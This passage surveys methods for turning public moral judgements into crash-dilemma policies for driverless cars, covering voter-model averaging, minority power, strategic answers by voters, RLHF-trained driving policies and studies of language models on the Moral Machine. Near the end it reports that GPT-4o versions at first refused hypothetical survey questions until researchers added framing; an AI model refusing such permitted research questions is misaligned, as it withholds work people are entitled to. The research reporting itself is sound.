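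The Thurstone–Mosteller model cannot produce this electorate. It gives each outcome an average score and adds noise with the same spread to all of them. If left has a higher average score than braking, any ranking with left above braking is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. Forty per cent of voters rank brake, left, right and nobody ranks left, brake, right, so braking would need the higher average. But 35% rank right, left, brake and nobody ranks right, brake, left, so left would also need the higher average, which is impossible.

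When the pattern does hold, the option with the higher average score has the advantage in every such pair of rankings. A voting rule that treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking, then cannot select the lower-scoring option without also selecting the higher-scoring one. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that every such rule selects the option with the highest average score, either alone or in a tie. These rules include plurality, Borda, Copeland and most other familiar ones. The car can therefore choose the option with the highest average score without holding an election.

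The summary model also prevents a second kind of inconsistency. Under the Borda count, removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins, but if u and v become unavailable, y wins. A car could therefore choose differently between x and y depending on whether u and v were also available, even though it would take neither. With the summary model, removing losing options cannot change the winner under Borda or Copeland.

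*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the result to more voting rules and to other noise distributions, such as Poisson and gamma. It suggests that a designer could defend a car's decision by citing the merits of all the rules that agree on it.

That defence is weaker than it sounds, because voting rules that agree about the imaginary electorate may still disagree about the real one. A public whose members have very different weights can look like the one in the table above. Averaging their weights replaces it with a public that shares one set of weights and differs only by random noise. The theorem settles the argument over voting rules only after this averaging has removed the disagreement between people.

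### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. In each test, they found the Borda winner among several options twice, once with the true weights and once with weights learned from the voters' simulated answers. The table gives the share of tests in which the two winners matched.

| Simulated setting | 30 answers per voter | 100 answers per voter |
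|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| Same, with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Same, with 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Same, with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The Moral Machine has 23 features and about 14 answers per visitor, a harder case than any in the table. It also has far more voters, and the second row suggests that errors partly cancel out as the number of voters grows. The team concedes that 14 answers may be too few for accurate models of individuals. They could not run the same test on the real data, because nobody knows which outcome the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in a vote on a new dilemma.

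"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" tests the averaging step on real data. For 3,000 dilemmas, it compares the outcome chosen by the averaged weights with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and in 95.1% of those with ten.

These last two figures measure how well a summary of the models reproduces a vote by the same models. They could be just as high if the models misrepresented every visitor, and they do not show whether the chosen outcome is morally right. The 98.2% figure also means that the averaged weights give a different result from the modelled majority in about one in 55 two-option dilemmas.

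### When the average overrules the vote

Three voters are enough to show how this happens. Two have the weights (−1.5, 0.5) from the earlier example. The third has (−0.2, 3), so cares little about how many people die but a great deal about whether they crossed illegally. The car must kill either two illegal crossers or one passenger.

| | Weights | Score for killing the crossers | Score for killing the passenger | Chance of choosing to kill the crossers |
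|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | (−1.5, 0.5) | −2.5 | −1.5 | 16% |
| Voter 2 | (−1.5, 0.5) | −2.5 | −1.5 | 16% |
| Voter 3 | (−0.2, 3) | 2.6 | −0.2 | 99.7% |
| Averaged weights | (−1.07, 1.33) | −0.80 | −1.07 | 61% |

The averaged weights favour killing the two crossers, because the third voter's gap of 2.8 outweighs the other two voters' gaps of 1. But the three voters' own chances of choosing that outcome average only 44%, so the modelled vote favours killing the passenger by 56% to 44%. The results differ because no preference can count for more than one person in a vote, however strong it is.

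The weights come only from choices, so they don't distinguish a strongly held preference from a consistently applied one. The third voter might care passionately about traffic law or might just follow an easy rule without exception. Someone who agonises over each dilemma and sometimes changes their mind gets smaller weights and so has less influence on the average. Averaging therefore doesn't reliably give strong preferences more influence, which is the reason some people would give for defending it.

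Scaling every voter's weights to the same overall length would remove this effect. In the example, averaging the scaled weights selects killing the passenger, as the vote does. Another solution is to skip the averaging, which Noothigattu and colleagues introduced because running millions of models in a split second seemed impractical. For a choice between two outcomes, however, computing the exact modelled vote takes about 30 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second. A car could also carry a random sample of 10,000 models, enough to estimate the vote to within about one percentage point.

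### How much say a minority gets

Averaging let the third voter in the example get their way against two others, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, reach a less favourable conclusion about how it treats minorities. They imagine a public of two groups, give everyone in a group the same weights, and scale both groups' weights to the same length. They then ask how often the averaged weights produce the smaller group's choice when the two groups disagree.

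The answer depends on the size of the smaller group and on the angle between the two groups' weights, pictured as arrows. Suppose 70% of people care only about the number killed, with weights (−1, 0), and 30% care only about illegal crossing, with weights (0, 1). The arrows are at right angles, and averaging everyone's weights gives (−0.7, 0.3). When the groups disagree, the car chooses the minority's preferred outcome only if the two outcomes differ more than 7/3 times as much in legality as in numbers. The disputed dilemmas span an angle of 90 degrees, and the minority gets its way in about 23 of those degrees. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, as Feffer and colleagues assume, that is about 26% of the disputed dilemmas.

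For any two groups, the formula is:

minority's share of disputes = (angle between the average and the majority's weights) ÷ (angle between the two groups' weights)

For a minority of 30%, it gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
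| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority wins close to a proportionate share of disputes when it disagrees little with the majority. As the disagreement grows, disputes become more common and the minority wins a smaller share of them. At 150 degrees, the average is so close to the majority's preferences that the minority loses nearly three-quarters of all dilemmas.

Whether averaging is unfair to this minority depends on the alternative. The minority does better under averaging than under a majority vote on each dilemma, where it would lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a group making up 30% of the public should win about 30% of the disputes.

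The team's percentages are not estimates for a real population, because people in real groups disagree with each other and real accidents are not spread evenly over every combination of features. The team argues that the problem would persist in a more varied public, but does not measure how large it would be.

### Answers given to steer the result

So far we have assumed that everyone answers honestly. If people knew that their answers would control real cars, some would have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Feffer and colleagues treat this as a game in which each group reports whatever weights will bring the average closest to the weights it actually prefers.

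The majority has a decisive advantage in this game. In the example, its true weights are (−1, 0), but it can report (−0.90, −0.43), pretending that it especially wants to protect people who cross illegally. The average then works out as follows:

0.7 × (−0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) ≈ (−0.63, 0)

The majority's false concern for illegal crossers cancels out the minority's real view. The averaged weights now point in the same direction as the majority's true weights, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 26% to zero. The minority can't counter this, because its honest answer is already its best reply.

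Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's report in this way. If the game settles, so that neither group could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. The game never settles if the groups' weights are more than about 155 degrees apart for a minority of 30%, or more than about 125 degrees apart for a minority of 45%. Each group then always has a reason to change its report again, and the car's behaviour would depend on when the survey closed.

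The groups do not need to organise. According to Feffer and colleagues, individuals only need to know which way the average leans and how large each group is, and published survey results would provide much of this. The Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to answer strategically, because the online game had no announced effect on any car. A survey that set the rules for real cars would give passengers, cyclists and manufacturers a much stronger incentive to do so. Fioravanti and colleagues also warn that people could vote several times, and they leave both kinds of manipulation as open problems for this method.

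### Borrowing information between voters

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) address the shortage of answers by assuming that the members of a group, such as a country, have weights scattered around a group average. Their model jointly estimates the average, the scatter, each person's weights and which weights tend to go together. If people who strongly favour babies usually favour pregnant women too, a visitor's answer about a baby is also evidence of how they would treat a pregnant woman.

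They also replaced the separate character types with 18 abstract features, such as "old" and "female". An elderly woman counts as both, and every answer about an elderly character helps estimate the weight given to age.

The team used data from 10,000 visitors who had completed a session. They fitted the model to the first eight answers from samples of 4 to 128 people and predicted each person's other five. The model's accuracy rose as the sample grew. A version that treated everyone as unrelated did not improve, since one person's answers did not affect the estimates for anyone else. The full model also did better than versions that gave everybody the same weights. This test is more demanding than the one behind the 98.2% figure because it compares predictions with real people's choices.

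Kim and colleagues found further support for the model in response times. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American visitors, people answered more slowly when the model predicted a nearly even chance of either choice. This would be expected if people also find those choices difficult.

A shared group average also prevents the runaway weights described earlier, because the model treats extreme values as unlikely. But when someone with unusual views has given only eight answers, the model pulls their estimated weights towards everyone else's, so a real minority may look more like the majority than it is. Kim and colleagues deliberately leave open how to combine the individual models. They suggest using the method of Noothigattu and colleagues, which would bring back the problems of averaging.

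Asking fewer people more questions also helps. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project for a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations judged who should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. The charity could identify the people its decisions affected, but for cars that group includes nearly everyone who uses a street.

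### One model for everybody at once

Designers could also skip the individual models and fit one set of weights to everyone's answers together, as developers often do when they tune chatbots on human ratings. This makes better use of sparse data, but the standard fitting methods can violate Pareto optimality, the basic requirement that the collective ranking place one outcome above another if every voter does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves this, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the details of the proof.

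*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a counterexample with two outcomes that have almost identical features, though every voter prefers the same one. Ranking this pair wrongly adds almost nothing to the fitted model's total penalty, so the fitting procedure misranks it to reduce larger penalties on other comparisons.

Averaging individual weights avoids this failure because an outcome that scores higher than another for every voter also scores higher on average. Averaging can still overrule a majority, as the three-voter example shows, and the proof shows that a version of this failure also occurs in the pooled model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) looks for ways to make pooled models follow both unanimous and majority preferences.

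Both methods are also limited because a single set of weights can only add up separate effects. Suppose the public would save a child before an elderly person when both cross legally, but the elderly person when both cross illegally. No weight on age can produce both answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes two remedies, adding features until the desired ranking becomes possible or using a more flexible model. Here, a feature for "child crossing illegally" would be enough, but a designer would have to know in advance that it was needed.

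A designer can also calculate Borda scores without weights. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) estimates an outcome's score as the share of its comparisons it wins, and proves that the estimate becomes accurate with enough people, even if each answers only a few questions. But rarely shown outcomes need more data, and an outcome that nobody has judged gets no score. The method could therefore work for a short list of general policies, but not for individual crashes, because millions of different accidents are possible.

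### Medians and random draws

Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. Random dictatorship draws one person at random and uses that person's weights for everyone. The table shows the result of each rule on the earlier examples.

| Rule | Whom the car kills in the three-voter example | Disputes won by a 30% minority at 90° |
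|---|---|---|
| Average of weights scaled to equal length | The passenger | 26% if everyone is honest |
| Majority vote on each dilemma | The passenger | 0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | The passenger | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | The passenger, with probability 2/3 | 30% on average |

The median protects against extreme answers. In the three-voter example, it stays at (−1.5, 0.5) no matter how large the third voter's weights become, and no individual can gain by lying, though a coordinated group sometimes can. In the two-group model, the median is always the majority's own set of weights, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

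Random dictatorship gives the minority its proportionate share at any angle. It also removes the reason to lie, because a person's answers matter only if that person is drawn, and then they will want the car to follow their real views. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the usual objections, that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who is not drawn. In cars, a single draw for the whole fleet would give the minority everything or nothing, while a new draw for each accident would make identical cars behave differently in identical situations. Such a fleet would be hard for engineers to test, and its choices would be hard for victims to accept.

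As a compromise, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the public with a handful of typical models instead of one. That would preserve large disagreements, but their theorem would no longer apply, and the designer would have to choose a voting rule after all.

### Voting over ethical principles

The public could also vote on principles instead of victims' features. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried this with 51,122 Moral Machine respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas. They wrote six principles as simple rules. Three are designed to save the most lives, the most human lives and the most years of human life, respectively. Two require the car to sacrifice itself rather than involve pedestrians, and one of these also requires it to avoid swerving otherwise. The last protects pedestrians who cross legally.

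The team counted how often each respondent's choices fitted each principle, then gave the principles seats in an imaginary 100-member parliament in proportion to their support. The parliament voted on the dilemmas in three ways: by simple majority, by letting the largest party decide everything, and by a version of the Borda count. In the Borda version, each member gave each option 1, 0 or −1 points, so members whose principle did not settle the case could give 0. For instance, if both groups cross on red, the principle about legal crossing favours neither.

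Borda voting seemed to satisfy more principles on average, but results varied widely between dilemmas, and Kuilman and colleagues decline to call it the best rule. They consider the wording of the principles a bigger problem than the voting. To count years of life, they assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone lives to 85. One child therefore counts as much as three elderly people, although nobody voted on that ratio. When a car "sacrifices itself", its passengers die. They also left out virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character of the person acting, because they could not turn it into a formula, so the vote did not represent people who think in those terms.

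The clicks are also weak evidence of the principles people hold, because choosing to save three pedestrians crossing legally instead of one passenger fits several of the six rules.

### Ruling out what people cannot accept

All these methods look for a single winner. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask instead which options a society should be willing to accept. Voters rank the options and mark the ones they find acceptable. The result can include many options or none, and somebody else then chooses among any that remain.

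The simplest rule accepts any option that enough voters approve of, for example half. This can fail to protect a minority, because it treats mild dislike spread across the public the same as one group's intense objection. A second rule therefore gives groups veto power in proportion to their size. Thirty voters out of 100 can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all think more than 70% of the options are better.

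That rule protects minorities but can allow options that hardly anyone supports. Dong and colleagues combine the two ideas by comparing the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve. If 30 voters object and the other 70 approve, the group's power is 30/70, or 43%. The group can then block an option if all its members think more than 57% of the options are better. A group of nearly half the voters can block almost anything it dislikes, and any option that remains must have the approval of at least half the voters.

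The team tested these rules on several datasets, including 137 sets of weights learned from Moral Machine answers, with each set acting as a voter. In each of 60 trials, the voters judged 100 policies for a car. The proportional veto alone accepted at least one policy without majority support in every trial, while the combined rule never did. Every trial also included at least one policy that all 137 voters approved of. Adding a further test for clearly better alternatives usually left only such policies.

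A policy that everyone finds acceptable would avoid much of the conflict between majority and minority. However, the researchers generated the approvals from the weights, using cut-offs they chose themselves, rather than asking people what they would accept. They also assume that voters answer truthfully, but a group that understood the rules could try to extend its veto by rejecting policies it actually finds acceptable.

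## Neural networks trained on human moral judgements or compared with them

The voter models in the previous section give each feature of an accident a fixed weight, so a designer has to add any important combination of features by hand. A neural network can find such combinations itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to tune chatbots, a reward model learns from people's comparisons. A second network, the policy, then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that get high scores from the reward model.

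Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, applied this method to crash dilemmas. They concluded that their network had learned ethics as people practise it, but a training fault would explain their results at least as well.

### From paired comparisons to a driving policy

The Ethical Decision Head is an add-on for a car's driving software that would take over only when braking could not prevent a collision. It receives 40 numbers that describe the scene, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. It then picks one of three actions: stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

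To train the reward model, the team showed people pairs of simulated drives and asked which was more ethically appropriate. The reward model, R, gives each drive a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952 turns two scores into a prediction:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula works much like the Thurstone–Mosteller model, with a slightly different curve. The larger change is that the scores come from a network instead of a weighted sum of features.

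As with the voter models, the software makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of each choice's probability. If the network scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater prefers A and 1.31 when the rater prefers B. Improbable answers therefore change the network most. This helps to correct its mistakes, but with few raters it also gives a careless click a lot of influence.

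The policy learns from a weighted sum of rewards:

R_total = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned

R_base contains safety rules that the designers wrote, and R_learned is the reward model's score. A third term, for an explicit ethical rule, is normally off. Suppose that swerving left scores 1 on the safety rules and −0.5 on the reward model, while swerving right scores 0 and 0.5. Left then totals −0.05 and right 0.35, so the raters' preference outweighs the safety rules. Training ran for two million steps. After each batch of attempts, the software raised the probability of actions that had earned more reward than expected and lowered the probability of the others.

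### Did the network learn human ethics?

To evaluate the policy, Mbrice and colleagues labelled each of 200 written scenarios with the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. Swerving left was correct in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. They trained on 160 scenarios and tested on the other 40.

The policy trained with human feedback matched the labels in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the team trained the policy on the designers' reward alone, agreement peaked at 90.3% on a training curve. That figure cannot be a score on the same test, because 40 scenarios can give 90% or 92.5% but nothing in between. The policy clearly learned the rule better without feedback, but comparing the two percentages does not show how much better.

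Mbrice and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters. They report that the policy chose self-sacrifice over minimizing casualties in about half of the scenarios, and argue that the raters rewarded heroism. They also point to omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing.

However, the policy never swerved left, which was the labelled choice in half of the 200 scenarios, so it disagreed with at least half of the labels. A program that always swerved left would have matched 50% of them, more than the trained network did.

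The pattern of errors doesn't look like a moral preference either. If the test set had the same mix of labels as the full set, 20 of its scenarios called for staying on course or swerving right, and the network got 17 of those correct. It would then have followed the casualty rule almost everywhere except where the rule required a left turn. Omission bias should discourage swerving in both directions, but the network did swerve right. Self-sacrifice is also a puzzling explanation, because the labels count only pedestrians, so a path that killed the passengers and spared every pedestrian would already match the label.

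The team's account of the training supports a more ordinary explanation, overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data instead of a general pattern. At some point the reward model's scores levelled off while the policy's performance on the casualty measure kept falling, and a figure caption attributes this to overfitting to "human preference noise". If that is right, the policy did not faithfully learn the raters' ethics.

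The study also used only two raters, both from a college population and neither trained in moral philosophy. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply to this pair and may not hold for people in general. Counting how often the two raters preferred self-sacrifice, and how often they agreed with each other, would be a direct check. Another check would be to swap left and right in every scenario. A policy based on moral preferences would then swap its answers too, but one with a fault in its left-turn output would still never go left.

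The team also trained a "Kantian" version, for which the correct action was always to stay on course. The policy learned this reliably, but as Mbrice and colleagues say, a program that ignored the scene would have done just as well.

### Other driving policies with ethical costs or human ratings

Designers can also write an ethical cost function themselves, without asking raters, and train a policy on it. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained such a policy on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo's cars had recorded in American cities, and tested it in simulation on 75 others. The policy earns rewards for progress, speed and comfort, and incurs a cost based on the risk to road users.

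They limit the total risk instead of just subtracting it from the reward. Subtraction can let a policy accept more danger if it makes enough progress. To enforce the limit, the training software keeps increasing the penalty for risk until the policy complies. The software also replays dangerous moments more often during training because they are rare in recorded traffic.

The table shows the average risk for four versions, using the strictest limit where there was one.

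| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Driving rewards only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Everyone's risk subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical version in the last row reduced risk to others the most, but the selfish version above it achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction. Li and Okhrin explain that a car protecting itself drives more smoothly and avoids collisions that would also have hurt someone else. The remaining difference, 0.028, is small compared with the variation between scenes, although the ethical version also did better at two looser limits. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the policy to avoid risk, and much less came from choosing whose risk to count.

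In one scene, a car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The version trained only with driving rewards tried to squeeze past, while the ethical version stayed behind. The team measured risk with the same formula it used in training, so the results show that the policy learned the formula but don't test whether the formula measures danger correctly.

Waymo has published human ratings of driving for researchers. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control near the car. For some of the clips, trained raters scored three paths the car could take over the next five seconds. Each path starts with ten points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when faults combine. None of the criteria concerns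 whom the car should endanger, and a near miss with a pedestrian starts with the same two-point deduction as an illegal turn.

An outside team used these ratings as the reward for a driving model called Poutine, which scored 7.99 out of 10 on hidden test clips. A similar model, AutoVLA, was rewarded for staying close to the path the car had actually driven, and scored 7.56. The models also had different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Human feedback can evidently improve driving in difficult scenes, but these raters were judging competence rather than ethics.

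Other teams use human preferences to adjust a car's driving style. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts predicted paths to individual tastes, and *Drive My Way* (2026) changes the balance of safety, efficiency and comfort to follow a user's instructions. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) includes models of the human brain in the reward. These systems learn the passenger's preferences but not those of a nearby cyclist, even though a passenger's taste for brisk driving affects the cyclist's risk.

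### How close language models come to human answers

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about right and wrong, so they might share people's moral preferences without special training. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested this by turning the Moral Machine's pictures into written dilemmas. Each prompt describes two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model is asked which is better.

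The researcher then calculates the same nine AMCEs for the model as for the website's visitors. The distance between the two sets of numbers measures how closely they match:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m stands for the model's AMCEs and h for the human ones. Suppose a model matches people on seven attributes but has an AMCE of 0.9 instead of 0.6 for saving humans over pets, and −0.1 instead of 0.2 for saving fit people. Its distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

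A model that flips a coin is a useful benchmark because all its AMCEs are zero, so its distance from human answers depends only on the human values. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, quote rounded human values that put this distance at roughly 1.1 to 1.2. They tested 52 models and found distances from 0.6, for one version of GPT-4, to 2.0, for two small models in Google's Gemma 2 family. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, so a typical open model was about as far from human answers as the coin-flipping model.

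Newer versions were not always closer to human moral judgements. An update to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 doubled its distance, from 0.8 to 1.6. A manufacturer that installed a routine update could therefore change its cars' moral choices without intending to.

### Model size and reasoning

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. Most judged 10,000 dilemmas each. Those that reason at length before answering judged only the first 5,000, because they took longer. Distance fell steadily with size:

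D ∝ S^−0.10

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to the human answers, and halving the distance requires a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounts for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50).

Extended reasoning helped too, mostly in small models. The table shows what two of Takemoto's fitted equations imply for different sizes.

| Parameters | Predicted distance | Reduction from extended reasoning |
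|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | 30% |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | 20% |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | 9% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | None |

On this fit, a model needs about 10 billion parameters to come as close to human choices as coin flips would, and even the largest models are only about a third closer. Release date made no difference once Takemoto had accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study provides little evidence about newer ones. He also had to rely on outside estimates of the size of proprietary models.

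*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found a similar effect of model size using different moral questions. Most models' answers were more opposed to harming someone for a greater good than ordinary people's, and more in favour of helping everyone impartially, but larger models' answers were closer to the public's.

### The same dilemma in different words

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran Takemoto's original experiment and found that his scenarios were unbalanced. For example, choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group in about 75% of dilemmas about the number of lives, and the pets in about 75% of dilemmas about species. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to prefer larger groups and pets, with AMCEs of about 0.5 for each.

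This may explain some of the strangest results. Using the same method, Ahmad and Takemoto report that the two small Gemma 2 models preferred saving fewer lives (−0.4) but also preferred humans to pets (0.6). A model that always answered "Case 2" would score −0.5 and 0.5 on these measures. It would also appear to favour passengers and to have no preference about obeying the law, as the Gemma models did.

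The imbalance also affects how to interpret the scaling study, because Takemoto reused his 2024 procedure and does not say whether he rebalanced the scenarios. If small models often choose an answer by its label, part of the improvement with size may come from larger models responding to the content of the question rather than from a change in moral preferences.

Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas and asked each one in 16 equivalent formats. The most consistent model they tested this way, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of dilemmas. Turning the final instruction into a question changed 11% of its answers, and swapping the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" changed 37%. Replacing those labels with "(A)" and "(B)" and also swapping them changed 52%.

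People are not perfectly consistent either, and 11% is within the range for hard cases in the kidney studies. Some of the model's answers would have changed even with identical wording, because the team used a setting that adds randomness. Neither point explains a change of 37% or 52%.

The model was much more consistent on some attributes than on others. Oh and Demberg compared its answers to three wordings of dilemmas in which the groups differed in only one respect. On average, the three answers were not all the same in 16% of dilemmas about humans and pets, 22% about the number of lives, 59% about age and 70% about gender. Three random choices would differ 75% of the time. The model therefore had a fairly stable preference for humans and for larger groups, but almost none on gender. That is not a defect if a car should ignore gender, but it means that the model's choice of whom to save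 can depend on how the dilemma is worded.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) still presented every pair of situations in both orders, because models favour options in certain positions. It also notes that the order of questions shifts human moral judgements, and that nobody has settled whether models are more sensitive to such details than people are.

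A model's moral verdicts may depend more on the point of view of a description than on its formatting. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday disputes from an online forum. Small edits to the text had little effect on their verdicts, but retelling the story from another point of view had a large effect. An engineer using such a model in a car would have to choose whose point of view the description takes, such as the passenger's or the cyclist's.

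### Political personas and other instructions

Telling a model who it is supposed to be can also change its answers. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave three models 14 personas, such as "You are a progressive person", before each dilemma. They compared the answers with those of Moral Machine visitors from the matching group.

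Politics had the largest effect. The conservative and progressive versions of GPT-4o were 0.48 apart on the distance measure, although conservative and progressive visitors to the website barely differed. The conservative version favoured people of higher social status, and the progressive version favoured people of lower status. The model seems to have exaggerated a political stereotype. The progressive version's distance from progressive visitors was 1.16, about the same as if it had chosen by flipping a coin.

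The dilemmas came from Takemoto's method, so label bias may have distorted some of these figures. Label bias is less likely to explain the reversal on status, because both versions of the model were given the same scenarios.

A manufacturer would have no reason to give its car a political identity, but would still have to write instructions for it. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley dilemmas under ten ethical framings, including altruism, fairness and obeying the law, and found that the framing changed how often the models intervened. Ahmad and Takemoto cite evidence that models also show different moral biases in different languages, which would be a problem for a company that sells the same car in several countries.

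### Training a language model on moral preferences

Developers can train a preference into a model instead of relying on instructions. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of a game in which two players cooperate or betray each other. In the "rational" version's examples, the player chooses whatever earns them the most. In the "moral" version's examples, the player gives equal weight to their own earnings and to what they would earn if the other player behaved the same way.

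In a simplified version of the game, each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both betray, and a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 90. Against a partner who is sure to cooperate, the rational player betrays, because 90 is more than 65. The moral player cooperates, because it values cooperation at 65 and betrayal at 57.5, the average of 90 and 25.

Lu and colleagues then asked about driverless cars, using questions from a 2016 survey by Bonnefon and colleagues. In the first set, a car could kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians. Both trained versions and the original GPT-4o answered in all 200 sessions that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice, compared with 74 to 79% of people. Because the original model's answers were already unanimous, this result cannot be attributed to the training.

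In the second set, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car if the passengers were themselves and either a relative or a co-worker.

| Car and companion | People | Original GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, relative | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, co-worker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects passengers, relative | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
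| Protects passengers, co-worker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the rational version's drop from 88 to 20 to self-interest, because it became less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice a relative. But a self-interested buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, and this version's interest in that car was zero. The average of 20 and the reported standard deviation are exactly what 40 answers of 100 and 160 answers of 0 would produce, so the same model seems to have given opposite answers to the same question in different sessions.

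The moral version was consistent, with scores of 66 and 67 for the car that saves the most lives. The original GPT-4o gave 66 and 71, so the training changed these scores little. Neither trained version reproduced people's tendency to approve of cars that save the most lives while preferring to buy ones that protect their own passengers. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples from a game can change a model's answers about cars, but not that the change will match the theory behind the examples.

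The models often refused to answer at first, so the team had to add an instruction saying that the questions were hypothetical, which would be false in a real car.

### Why matching the average is not enough

Even a perfect match with average human answers would be a poor qualification for driving, partly because a model can have a smaller distance from the public's average while agreeing with people less often. Suppose that in every dilemma about age, 75% of people would save the younger person. A model that chooses at random, saving the younger person 75% of the time, has the same AMCE as the public, 0.50, so its distance on age is zero. A model that always saves the younger person has an AMCE of 1.00 and a distance of 0.50. Yet the second model agrees with a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, and the first only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

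The measure therefore favours a model that reproduces the public's disagreement by behaving unpredictably. This also casts doubt on the finding that language models are more "uncompromising" than people, as Takemoto put it in 2024. GPT-4's AMCEs for saving humans and larger groups were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people, but any model that consistently sided with the majority would show the same difference.

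The distance also weights all nine attributes equally. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on gender gets the same score as one that differs by 0.3 on the number of lives, although the second difference could lead to more deaths. A model that treated men and women equally, as most people prefer when given that option, would move further from the Moral Machine's averages. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet shown whether a shorter distance means better judgement in practice.

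The written dilemmas also leave out most of the work of driving, because they tell the model who is on the road and who will die on each path. A car has to decide within milliseconds, and Ahmad and Takemoto point out that the large models with the most human-like answers are too slow for that. A smaller model might be fast enough, but judging by the scaling study's figures, its answers could be no closer to human ones than random choices.

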